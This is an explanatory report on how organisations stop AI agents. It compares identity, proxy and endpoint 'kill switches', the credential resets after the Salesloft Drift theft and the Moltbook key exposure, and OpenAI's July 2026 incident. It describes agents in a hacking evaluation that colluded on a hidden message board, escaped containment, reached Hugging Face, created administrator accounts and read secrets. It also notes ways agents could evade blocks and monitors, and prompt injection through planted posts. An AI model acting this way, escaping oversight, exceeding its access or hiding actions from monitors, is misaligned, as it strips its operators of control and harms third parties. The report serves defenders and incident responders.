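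Okta offers a vault that stores credentials such as the API key and gives them to the agent on demand, so nobody has to write them into the agent's code. An inactive agent cannot fetch the key again, but if it fetched the key at 9:55 and kept a copy, the copy still works, because deactivating the agent does not revoke the key with the payment provider. The vault helps most when the key expires soon.

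### Rotating the key instead

Suppose the administrator leaves the agent's identity active and rotates the payment key at 10:00. The payment provider creates a new key and cancels the old one. The administrator saves the new key in the shop's secret store under the same name as before. At 10:15 the harness fetches the new key from the store and continues paying refunds. If a run was in progress at 10:00, one payment may have failed.

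Rotation is supposed to replace only the secret. According to the documentation of Descope, another vendor of login software, rotating an access key produces a new secret and preserves the key's ID, roles, expiry and other settings. Revoking an agent's identity takes a separate command. Techzine reports that Okta's vault rotates agents' credentials automatically, and since October a company can also register an agent through a web address where the agent's developer manages its keys. The developer may then replace a key without any action by the company's administrator.

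Some harnesses read the key once, at startup, and keep it in memory. Rotating the key does stop such an agent, but by accident. The failed payments look like a technical fault, so whoever is on duty will probably restart the program, which then loads the new key.

Rotating a credential is the right response when it has leaked but the shop still trusts the agent. If a developer has published the payment key by mistake, a stranger can use it, and disabling the agent in Okta would stop the agent's refunds but leave the key working. Rotating the key shuts the stranger out and keeps the shop running. A platform can do the same for all its customers by resetting every credential at once.

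Deactivation is the right response when the agent itself is the problem, for example because it misreads claims or follows a prompt injection.

Sometimes the shop needs both, for example when a manipulated agent has sent its own key to an attacker. The administrator should first disable the agent and block its access to the secret store, and then rotate the key. If she rotates first, the agent may pick up the new key and leak that one too. After the rotation, any copy of the old key in the agent's memory is useless because the payment provider no longer accepts it, and the agent cannot fetch the new one.

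### Microsoft: one agent, one template or all of them

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID also works by refusing new tokens, but it lets an administrator choose how many agents to stop. As Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes, she can disable a single agent identity or the blueprint behind it, a template for creating similar agents. In Microsoft's example, several regional teams have each deployed a sales assistant with its own identity, and disabling the blueprint disables all of the assistants. She can also set a login rule that refuses tokens to every agent identity in the company, including those she did not create.

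Rencore, which sells tools for managing Microsoft software, labels one of the commands in its *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365* a "kill switch". The command sets a single field, "accountEnabled", to false in the blueprint's account record. Microsoft's guide explains how this blocks new tokens but does not mention the tokens that agents already hold, so a customer would have to test how long a disabled agent can keep working.

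The company-wide rule also misses agents created with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools, which registered them as ordinary applications without agent identities. Microsoft warns that some of its own products may fail under the rule, perhaps silently, and that staff may get around it by building agents under generic identities, which are harder to recognise. It recommends first running the rule in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. That takes time, so a company that wants the rule for emergencies should do the trial run beforehand.

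Deleting a blueprint is a poor way to stop its agents quickly, because Microsoft removes the agent identities in a background task that may run hours or days later. An administrator can restore a deleted identity within 30 days, but once the task has run, she has to restore each one separately.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), an outside analysis of how these identities work, points out that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every agent identity made from it, even in other companies' directories. Rotating the administrator's key doesn't remove a key that an attacker has added, so the administrator also has to look for credentials that nobody recognises. Datadog examined the design and its risks but did not test how quickly the off switch works.

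### MuleSoft: cutting the agent off from its model

MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary that connects business software, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft told customers the halt order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

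The technical instructions in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describe a more limited kill switch. It is a rule that an administrator adds to a model proxy, which relays calls between agents and a language model. When an agent calls the model, the proxy reads the agent's identity from its signed token and refuses the call if that identity is on the blocked list. The instructions cover blocking one agent at a time and do not mention blocking requests, sessions or whole accounts. They apply only to gateways that the customer runs itself. MuleSoft may offer the other levels elsewhere, but a buyer would need to ask where.

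The approach makes sense because an agent cannot choose a next step without its model. It also lets the clerk for whom the agent acts keep working, which might not be possible if the agent borrowed the clerk's account. The token can name both the agent and the clerk, and the proxy blocks by the agent's name. But the agent's payment key remains valid, and a payment that the harness has already started will go through.

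The claim about evasion holds only under certain conditions. An agent cannot easily forge a signed token, and the proxy rejects a blocked agent's requests however often it tries. But the administrator must have added the rule to every model proxy. An agent can get around the block if it has a key that gives it direct access to a model, or if it can start a sub-agent with a separate identity. The names must also match exactly, so a typo in the manually entered list leaves the agent running.

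### CrowdStrike: ending the process

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. An administrator can use it to terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. Unlike the login products, it acts on the running program.

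Customers could buy the product immediately, but part of it was not ready. CrowdStrike writes in its press release that the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The endpoint is the computer on which the agent runs. CrowdStrike does not define the gateway, which is presumably a point that the agent's traffic has to pass. At launch, then, the product could block an agent's traffic but could not yet end its process on the computer, which is what would be needed to stop an agent from deleting files there.

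Killing the process also leaves the agent's credentials valid. If the shop has a second copy of the refund agent on a machine outside the chosen group, that copy can still issue refunds. If the shop rents its agent from a platform, the process runs on the platform's servers, where the shop cannot install CrowdStrike's software.

| Product | Where it acts | What it stops, according to the vendor | What the refund agent could still do |
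|---|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | The login system | New tokens for one agent | Use old tokens until they expire; use keys that Okta did not issue |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The login system | New tokens for one agent, one blueprint or all agent identities | Use keys from other companies; perhaps use old tokens |
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | The relay to the model | The agent's calls to the model through protected relays | Finish a payment it has started; reach a model by another route |
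| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | The gateway, and "soon" the agent's machine | Execution, relaunch on chosen machines, company network access | Act from a machine that CrowdStrike does not cover |

The descriptions of what each product stops come from the vendors. The products overlap less than the shared name "kill switch" suggests, and a large company could sensibly use several. The shop in the example would protect its money better by revoking the payment key at the payment provider than by using any of these products, because revoking the key is the only step that works wherever the agent is running.

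### Knowing which agent to stop

All of these products require somebody to pick the agent to stop first. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, considers picking the agent the harder problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he agrees that a kill switch is like a brake, but adds that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it". A security team has to notice the harmful behaviour, find the agent responsible and act before the damage is done, and afterwards prove what the agent did.

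Parnes runs a security company himself, but the example supports his argument. The harm to the shop depends on how long it takes to notice the bad refunds, trace them to the agent, and end the agent's access. Faster revocation shortens only the last step. If the shop discovers the refunds when it does its monthly accounts, a token that expires in five minutes instead of fifty makes little difference.

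Tracing is difficult because the agent's actions look legitimate. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a supplier twice under a real employee's login, which looks to security software like an authorised user doing an authorised task. Okta, which sells an identity switch, says only 22 per cent of organisations have identities tied to their agents, which suggests that many companies could not use one.

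Vendors of kill switches have also started to sell detection. At the conference where it launched its switch, CrowdStrike (2026) announced software that it says recognises abnormal agent behaviour "even when no rule is broken". It also plans to buy Fiddler, whose software is meant to show what each agent did and why. CrowdStrike had earlier claimed that its monitoring can detect misuse and trigger the removal of access before damage occurs. Okta's November update uses CrowdStrike's software to find unregistered agents on company computers.

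MuleSoft pairs its switch with a monitor that can look for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain more permissions, and prompt injection. The customer has to add rules for what to look for, and without any, the monitor detects nothing and lets every request through. A person must review each alert before the switch blocks an agent. By default, the monitor waits an hour before it repeats the same kind of alert about the same agent, so staff who miss the first one may lose an hour.

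It is uncertain how well such monitors work. Anthropic tested its own on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in every run and caught only 8 in every run. That was a different system, and Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures do not apply to products that look for a refund agent's mistakes. They are still a reason to ask a vendor for its detection rate.

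Some companies automate the decision to shut an agent down. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a Trust3 AI product that can do this when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Automatic shutdown is faster than waiting for a person to respond, but a false alarm also stops agents that are working properly. That risk is easier to accept when the shutdown is reversible, as it is with Okta, Microsoft and MuleSoft.

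Few companies so far stop agents automatically. In a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, cited by PYMNTS, 11 per cent said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job. Another 38 per cent said they wait for a person to approve the action, and 24 per cent only log it.

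## Resetting every credential on a platform: Salesloft Drift and Moltbook

The agents that an administrator disables in Okta or Entra usually belong to her own company. A platform operator can also cut off other people's agents, by cancelling every credential at once. Two operators had reason to do this. In August 2025 a thief used stolen tokens to copy records from companies that used Drift, a chat agent. In January 2026 researchers found that anyone on the internet could read the keys of every agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Both operators wanted to shut out anyone who had copied the credentials and then let the legitimate agents back in.

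### Drift and the stolen tokens

Drift is a chatbot for company websites, owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their contacts, deals and support cases. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, including refresh tokens.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stores program code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud environment and copied the tokens for customers' connections.

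*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the intruder did with the tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Larsen and Lin's team at Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to at least 18 August | The intruder exports records from customers' Salesforce accounts |
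| 9 August | The intruder uses other Drift tokens to get into a few Google email accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens; Salesforce removes Drift from its app marketplace |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report on the thefts |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens, revokes them and disables Drift's connection to its email service |
| By 31 August | Salesforce disables its connections to Drift, then those to all other Salesloft products |
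| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, at first without some of its connections |

### Why one revocation was not enough

Larsen and colleagues write that the revocation of 20 August covered all active tokens "with the Drift application", but it evidently covered only the Salesforce connections, because Google still had to revoke email tokens eight days later. The last known theft from Salesforce was two days before the 20 August revocation, which could therefore only prevent the intruder from returning.

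Salesloft then asked customers to reconnect. An administrator had to disconnect Salesforce in Drift's settings, log in to Salesforce and authorise the connection again. This gave Drift a new token, which it presumably stored in the same environment as the stolen one. Mandiant's final summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. It reports no theft of new tokens, and in August Salesloft said it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity. Still, customers who reconnected promptly did so before investigators had cleared the system.

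On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also copied tokens for Drift Email, which connects Drift to customers' mailboxes. This was unsurprising, because the intruder had been inside the environment from which Drift ran its connections. Larsen and colleagues now advised all customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Google revoked the email tokens and disabled the connection itself. If it had only revoked the tokens, customers could have authorised Drift again the same day.

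Salesforce also disabled Drift's connections, including those to two other services it owns, Slack and Pardot. It then cut off all other Salesloft products. Salesloft had found no malicious activity in them and described the step as a precaution. The precaution was reasonable, because Mandiant had not yet established whether the intruder could have crossed from Drift into Salesloft's main product. By 6 September, Mandiant had verified that the two were separate and had found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side. The connection to Salesforce came back soon afterwards.

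Salesloft took Drift offline to review and strengthen the whole application. It had also rotated the client keys that Drift uses to identify itself to other services, which it says invalidated all affected tokens. A refresh token normally works only with the key of the software that received it, so replacing a few central keys can disable a very large number of tokens. Rotating the refund agent's key left it running, but the rotation at Drift disabled tokens that customers had granted, and only those customers could grant new ones.

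### What customers had to rotate themselves

Salesloft could reset the OAuth connections centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with fixed API keys, and they had to revoke each key at the service that issued it. Drift's settings page listed their connections, but they could no longer open the page once Drift was offline. Customers who had not yet revoked their keys presumably had to identify the connections from their own records.

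Each customer also had to search its Salesforce records for secrets and replace any it found, because these were separate from Drift's own tokens and still worked after the reset. Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted credentials, and they saw searches of the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are likely to contain such secrets because people asking for help sometimes paste in a password. The intruder had deleted traces of the export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, and customers could ask Salesforce which queries the intruder had run.

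Customers also depended on suppliers that used Drift. Sophos (2025), a security company, had never connected its own Drift to Salesforce, but it still rotated all Drift-related secrets and asked its suppliers with Drift connections whether the theft had affected them. Two said it had not, and a third had yet to answer when Sophos published its notice. Secureworks, which Sophos had bought, had shut down its Drift instance and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts, so it seems to have had nothing left to revoke.

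### What stopped working

With the Salesforce connection disabled, Salesloft no longer recorded sales activity in Salesforce, and changes to a contact or deal in one system did not reach the other. Automated rules that depended on Salesforce updates stopped running. Sales forecasts were inaccessible, and some users saw an out-of-date dashboard. Staff could still make calls, book meetings, send planned sequences of emails and import contacts from a file.

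Salesloft's other AI agents also kept running. Salesloft told customers that its agents for researching buyers and personalising emails were "not impacted" and would use data from the last synchronisation. That kept sales teams working, but if a buyer complained or cancelled after that synchronisation and the seller's staff recorded it only in Salesforce, the email agent would have continued to write to her as a promising lead. Whoever disconnects a data source should therefore decide which of the agents that use it may continue.

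When Drift itself went offline, the chat window disappeared from customers' websites. The code that loads it was still on their pages but did nothing. Chat and reporting came back after eleven days, but Salesloft was still restoring some connections to other companies' software.

Salesforce disconnected Salesloft with one decision. To reconnect, Salesloft's staff had to contact customers and help them reconcile records that had changed in both systems before switching synchronisation back on.

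### Moltbook: 1.5 million keys and 17,000 owners

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, the program that Summer Yue could not stop from deleting her email. Moltbook gives each agent an API key to post with, according to Okta's *Agents run amok*.

Three days after the launch, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that those keys were in an open database. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw, and 404 Media confirmed it by changing his Moltbook account with his permission. The cloud security company Wiz found it independently, and its *Hacking Moltbook* lists the exposed data as about 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone could also edit posts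 on the site.

Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook secured the table with the agents' keys 83 minutes later. Strangers could still edit posts for another hour and a quarter, and Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes, the last at 01:00 the next day. Securing the database would not stop somebody who had already copied the keys from using them. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reports that anyone else had copied them, but Moltbook could hardly rule it out.

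The 1.5 million keys belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per person. Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register or check whether an "agent" was an AI, so many of the keys probably did not belong to working agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted by Fortune (2026), described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

VKTR, a news site about AI at work, reports that Moltbook went offline temporarily and reset every agent's key. The evidence is weaker than for the Drift dates, because neither Wiz's timeline nor 404 Media's article mentions an outage or a reset. However, Moltbook's public code repository contains a request for a new key for an agent called "crawdad", whose key was "invalidated after security patch". Contributors were proposing solutions by 2 February, so Moltbook had invalidated at least some keys by then, and a reset of all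 of them is plausible.

### What a reset does on the owner's machine

OpenClaw agents typically run on their owners' computers, and 404 Media notes that owners have given the agents access to many of their accounts. Moltbook issued only one of the credentials such an agent holds.

| Part of the agent | After Moltbook resets its key |
|---|---|
| Account on Moltbook | Out of reach until the agent gets a new key |
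| Program and timer on the owner's computer | Still running |
| Access to the language model | Unchanged; the model provider issued that key |
| Access to the owner's email, files and other accounts | Unchanged |
| Public posts on Moltbook | Readable, if the site shows them without a key |
| Keys for other services sent in private messages | Still valid until someone revokes them at those services |

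Wiz found keys of this last kind in some of the private messages, where agents had shared OpenAI keys with each other in plain text. An owner may not have known that her agent had given away a key, so she would have had no reason to revoke it unless somebody told her.

A log in ChatBotKit's *Moltbook Daily Heartbeat & Owner Verification Issue* shows how one agent behaved when it was locked out of its account. The agent ran daily at ChatBotKit, a company that hosts agents, and Moltbook had locked its account until its owner completed a verification step. Its key had not been reset and was still valid, but the lock had a similar effect. The agent started its run as usual and fetched Moltbook's instructions, but Moltbook refused its requests to open its home page and to vote for a post. The agent then read the public feed and picked out several popular posts, so text on Moltbook could still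 influence it even though it could no longer write there.

### Instructions in the other direction

Agents joined Moltbook by following a set of instruction files. A copy published as *Lumos Skill* on ClawHub, a library of such files, tells the agent how to register and then how to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", its routine of regularly checking for things to do. According to Schlicht, agents visited the site about every half hour. ClawHub's security review of the Moltbook file warns that its commands download files from Moltbook into the owner's home directory, and advises owners to inspect those files before running anything based on them.

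Moltbook's agents depended on the site for their accounts, and these instruction files also gave the site's operator some influence over what the agents did elsewhere. If an agent fetches its instructions on every visit, as the one at ChatBotKit did, the operator can change a single file and reach every such agent at its next visit, without needing passwords or access to the owners' computers. Meta presumably acquired this influence when it bought Moltbook in March 2026.

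Anyone who could edit the posts had a weaker version of the same power. Wiz notes that an outsider could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents read. An agent that followed them could have used its owner's email or files, which it could reach without Moltbook's keys. Wiz demonstrated the ability to edit only posts, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with the instruction files.

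An operator could use the channel in an emergency, for instance to tell agents to ask their owners for a new key. It would be a poor way to stop them, because an order to stop would reach the model as text, like Summer Yue's messages, and some agents might ignore it. Agents that had saved an older copy of the file might not see the order at all. Taking the site offline interrupts new instructions, but the agents carry on with their other tasks. An owner who wants to leave Moltbook permanently therefore has to delete the saved files and the heartbeat entry as well as the account.

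### The two resets compared

| | Salesloft Drift | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Who could revoke credentials | Salesloft with Salesforce; Google for email tokens; customers for API keys at other services | Moltbook for its own keys; owners for everything else |
| Who could stop the agent | Salesloft, which ran it | Each owner, on her own computer |
| Who had to be told | Customers' administrators, companies with connected software and sometimes a customer's own clients | The human owners |
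| How legitimate agents got back in | An administrator logged in to the connected service and authorised Drift again | At first no known way; later a login for owners |
| Whether a list of dependants existed | Yes, of customers and their connections | Yes, of accounts, but without proof that each was an agent |

The two cases differ most in who could stop the agents. Drift was one service on Salesloft's own systems, so Salesloft could end its activity on every customer's website at 6 a.m. on a Friday. Moltbook's operator could only exclude agents from the site. Stopping the agents altogether would have required thousands of owners to act, or the model providers to refuse to serve them.

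Salesloft could also tell its own agent from the thief because genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of network addresses. It told companies with connected software to treat any successful login with a Drift token from another address as suspect. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses would have refused logins from the intruder's own machines, but not from inside Drift's environment. Clari, which has since merged with Salesloft, now recommends this restriction to its customers. The restriction would be hard to apply to Moltbook because its agents connect from wherever their owners keep their computers.

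### Letting legitimate agents back in

After a mass reset, the operator has to give new credentials to the legitimate users without giving any to the thief. Salesloft could rely on Salesforce for this, because an administrator who wanted to reconnect Drift had to log in to Salesforce with her own account, and the intruder could not do that with Drift's tokens.

Moltbook had nothing comparable at first. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* reports O'Reilly's view that resetting every key would lock out every legitimate agent, because owners could not log in to the website or recover a key. He suggested two solutions.

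The first was to let each agent exchange its old key for a new one during a limited period. This would be convenient because the agent wouldn't need its owner. But a thief with a copy of the old key could make the exchange first and lock out the real agent. The method is safe only for keys that nobody has copied, and Moltbook could not easily tell which those were.

The second was to email new keys to the owners. That keeps an attacker out only if the addresses are correct and, as BeyondMachines adds, nobody has corrupted them. Wiz describes full read and write access to the database, so an attacker could have replaced an owner's address with his own before the reset. To be safe, Moltbook would have had to compare the addresses with a backup from before the exposure.

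A contributor to Moltbook's code, bablu4195-1, proposed verifying owners through their X accounts instead. Owners had claimed their agents by posting a message on X, so they could log in there to prove their identity and receive a new key. The exposed database contained X usernames, but it would not have helped a thief log in as an owner.

Another contributor rewrote the proposal so that the owner's identity always came from X's login process, never from information typed in by the person asking. Without this check, someone could pose as the owner by naming her account. The new version also made recovery links expire after one hour and limited how often anyone could request them. It was meant for agents that an owner had claimed, so it didn't help agents that had registered but never been claimed.

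It is unclear whether Moltbook adopted either version. The first was still waiting for approval when its author asked the site to look at it. Later copies of Moltbook's instructions describe a different process. In the copy on skills.cat, a site that collects such files, the owner verifies an email address so that she can log in and manage the agent's account, then posts the claim on X.

The new login created work for existing agents. ChatBotKit's log shows that Moltbook accepted its agent's key only to submit an owner's email address. The agent had no address to give and remained locked out. If anyone holding a key can name the owner, the platform's operator has to cancel stolen keys first, or a thief could submit his own address. Moltbook may make further checks that the log does not show.

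After getting a new key, the owner has to put it in the right place. The instructions recommend saving the key in a particular file but also allow the agent to keep it in its memory or "wherever you store secrets". An agent that has saved several copies of the key may keep using the old one after its owner has replaced one copy.

### Notice in an emergency

Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, said that the company had detected a security issue in Drift and asked administrators to reconnect to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) observes that the notice did not indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens. Administrators therefore had no reason to search their records for exposed passwords, although the thief may have been reading those records for days. Google's report publicly gave them that reason six days later.

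Salesloft could have told customers on the first day that theft was possible and which secrets to check, even if it did not yet know the full extent. Announcing a theft without evidence can cause needless alarm, but customers can easily reverse a precaution such as replacing a password. They cannot undo what somebody has already done with a stolen key.

The early notices also understated who was at risk. Salesloft first said that the incident did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection, but Google's finding about Drift Email contradicted this. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, investigated even though it had received no notice that the theft affected it. It found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the theft had exposed one email account through Drift Email. Elastic might have missed the exposed account if it had waited for a notice.

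According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the announcement that Drift would soon go offline came on 2 September, three days before the shutdown. The notice gave customers time to arrange another way for website visitors to reach them, but it also left a compromised service running for three more days. When Salesloft later restarted some systems for testing, it told customers to disregard any automated messages they might receive from Drift. Without that warning, a customer could easily have taken such a message as a sign that the intruder was back.

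The owners of agents on Moltbook were harder to warn, because an email address in the database did not show whether the agent linked to it was still running or had ever existed. By June 2026 Moltbook counted about 2.9 million registered agents, of which roughly 207,000 had a verified human owner. Moltbook could cancel the other agents' keys but could not be sure that those agents had owners to notify.

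## Stopping many agents at once: OpenAI's incident of July 2026

Unlike Moltbook's operator, OpenAI could stop its agents itself in July 2026, because it ran the models, the harness, the machines and the test the agents were working on. OpenAI still took more than three weeks after a security alert on 27 June to shut the test down. In that time, agents under test went outside their intended boundary and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

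These were test systems with reduced safeguards, and none was running in a product. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, also took part, but in a test configuration. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, so OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work.

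METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the incident at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff decided | What could still act afterwards |
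|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | Everything |
| 5 July | Take a compromised internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | The models, which OpenAI could put back on the same test |
| 7 July | Resume the evaluations with a rebuilt service | The same models on the same tasks |
| 19 July | Begin stopping active runs | Accounts and programs that the agents had created |
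| 20 July | Begin wider containment; block the evaluation from starting anywhere | Other work using the same family of models |
| 23 to 29 July | Shut down that family and lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | One overlooked version, until 29 July |

### The decision not to stop

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym. The agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, an internal service meant to supply them with software packages, and using it to reach further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

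OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have thought that a hacking test normally produces network scanning. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026), of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, accepts that evaluators may let an expected failure continue in order to study it, but only inside safe containment, and says they should stop once something threatens that containment. By that rule, the staff should have stopped the test, since they already knew that the agents had found a way into other parts of the network.

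An internal team had also seen an agent use the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. Yet the leaders who handled the next alert, in July, did not know about the board. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### Why the reset of 5 July did not deactivate the agents

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the outage and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt it, removed a login that many agents had shared, and blocked the routes they knew about.

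Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

Revoking the credentials did not affect the new board, because the agents created it with requests that did not require a login.

The restart also put the same models back on the same tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that its agents rarely gave up on them. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. The research model had also been in training while the first board and the earlier internet access existed, and clearing the board could not remove anything it had learned.

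The reset was therefore closer to rotating the refund agent's key than to deactivating the agent. OpenAI strengthened containment before the restart, as NIST, NSA and CISA advise, and this seemed to work at first, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But on 8 July an attempt succeeded through a flaw nobody at OpenAI knew about. A better-informed team might also have missed the flaw, but it could have kept the research model off the test until somebody had explained the earlier behaviour.

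### What Hugging Face could do from its side

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company responded by closing the entry paths, rebuilding the compromised machines, and revoking and replacing credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access.

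Hugging Face could do all of this without knowing where the agents came from. When it published its notice on 16 July, it still did not know which model powered them, so it could not ask the model's operator to stop them. Its measures protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept working inside OpenAI's network for another six days.

To investigate, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

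On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

### Shutting down the test, then the models

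An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

That delay shows that accounts and programs an agent created can remain after its run ends. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and ended six groups of programs that agents had started on the servers. Other agents can also use what remains. On 19 July, agents built on another internal model found a signing key from the earlier activity and used it to give themselves administrator access. Stopping every agent involved in the earlier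 activity would not have prevented this.

Responders then blocked ExploitGym completely, cut most of the research environment's network connections and removed Artifactory from it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, which gives each agent an isolated computer to work on.

Stopping the model took longer than stopping the test, because other research used the same family of models. By 23 July staff reported that all of this work had ended. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version, which was receiving little traffic. An inventory of the kind NIST recommends would have helped, provided it listed every version in use.

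### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task. It has also extended its use of AI models that check other models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

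This rule calls for a stop when there is doubt, but it might not have changed the 27 June decision, because staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing and judged it acceptable. Much would have depended on whether the alert counted as severe. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would work in a different one.

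In August, OpenAI was still working on a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it has paged do not respond. It described "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. It also promised to decide who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart matters most given what happened on 7 July, but OpenAI did not say who would hold it.

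### The wider pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also stopped work that had no direct part in it. The company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until at least 26 August. Customers' agents were unaffected because, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the pause did not extend to all research, training or customer-facing products.

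OpenAI reports "great cost" and delays to its research but gives no total. Experts consulted by Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a continuing expense and uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

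Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. More than two months after the July incident, the agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and improved its shutdown systems. It found no easy route to the internet that an agent could have used while hiding from the monitors.

Outside confirmation is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

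### Rehearsing the stop

OpenAI's staff worked out during the emergency how to stop these agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes rehearsing this with a "stand-down drill". An organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access its systems. It should run the drill while the agents are working as a team, and give them no access to real systems until they pass.

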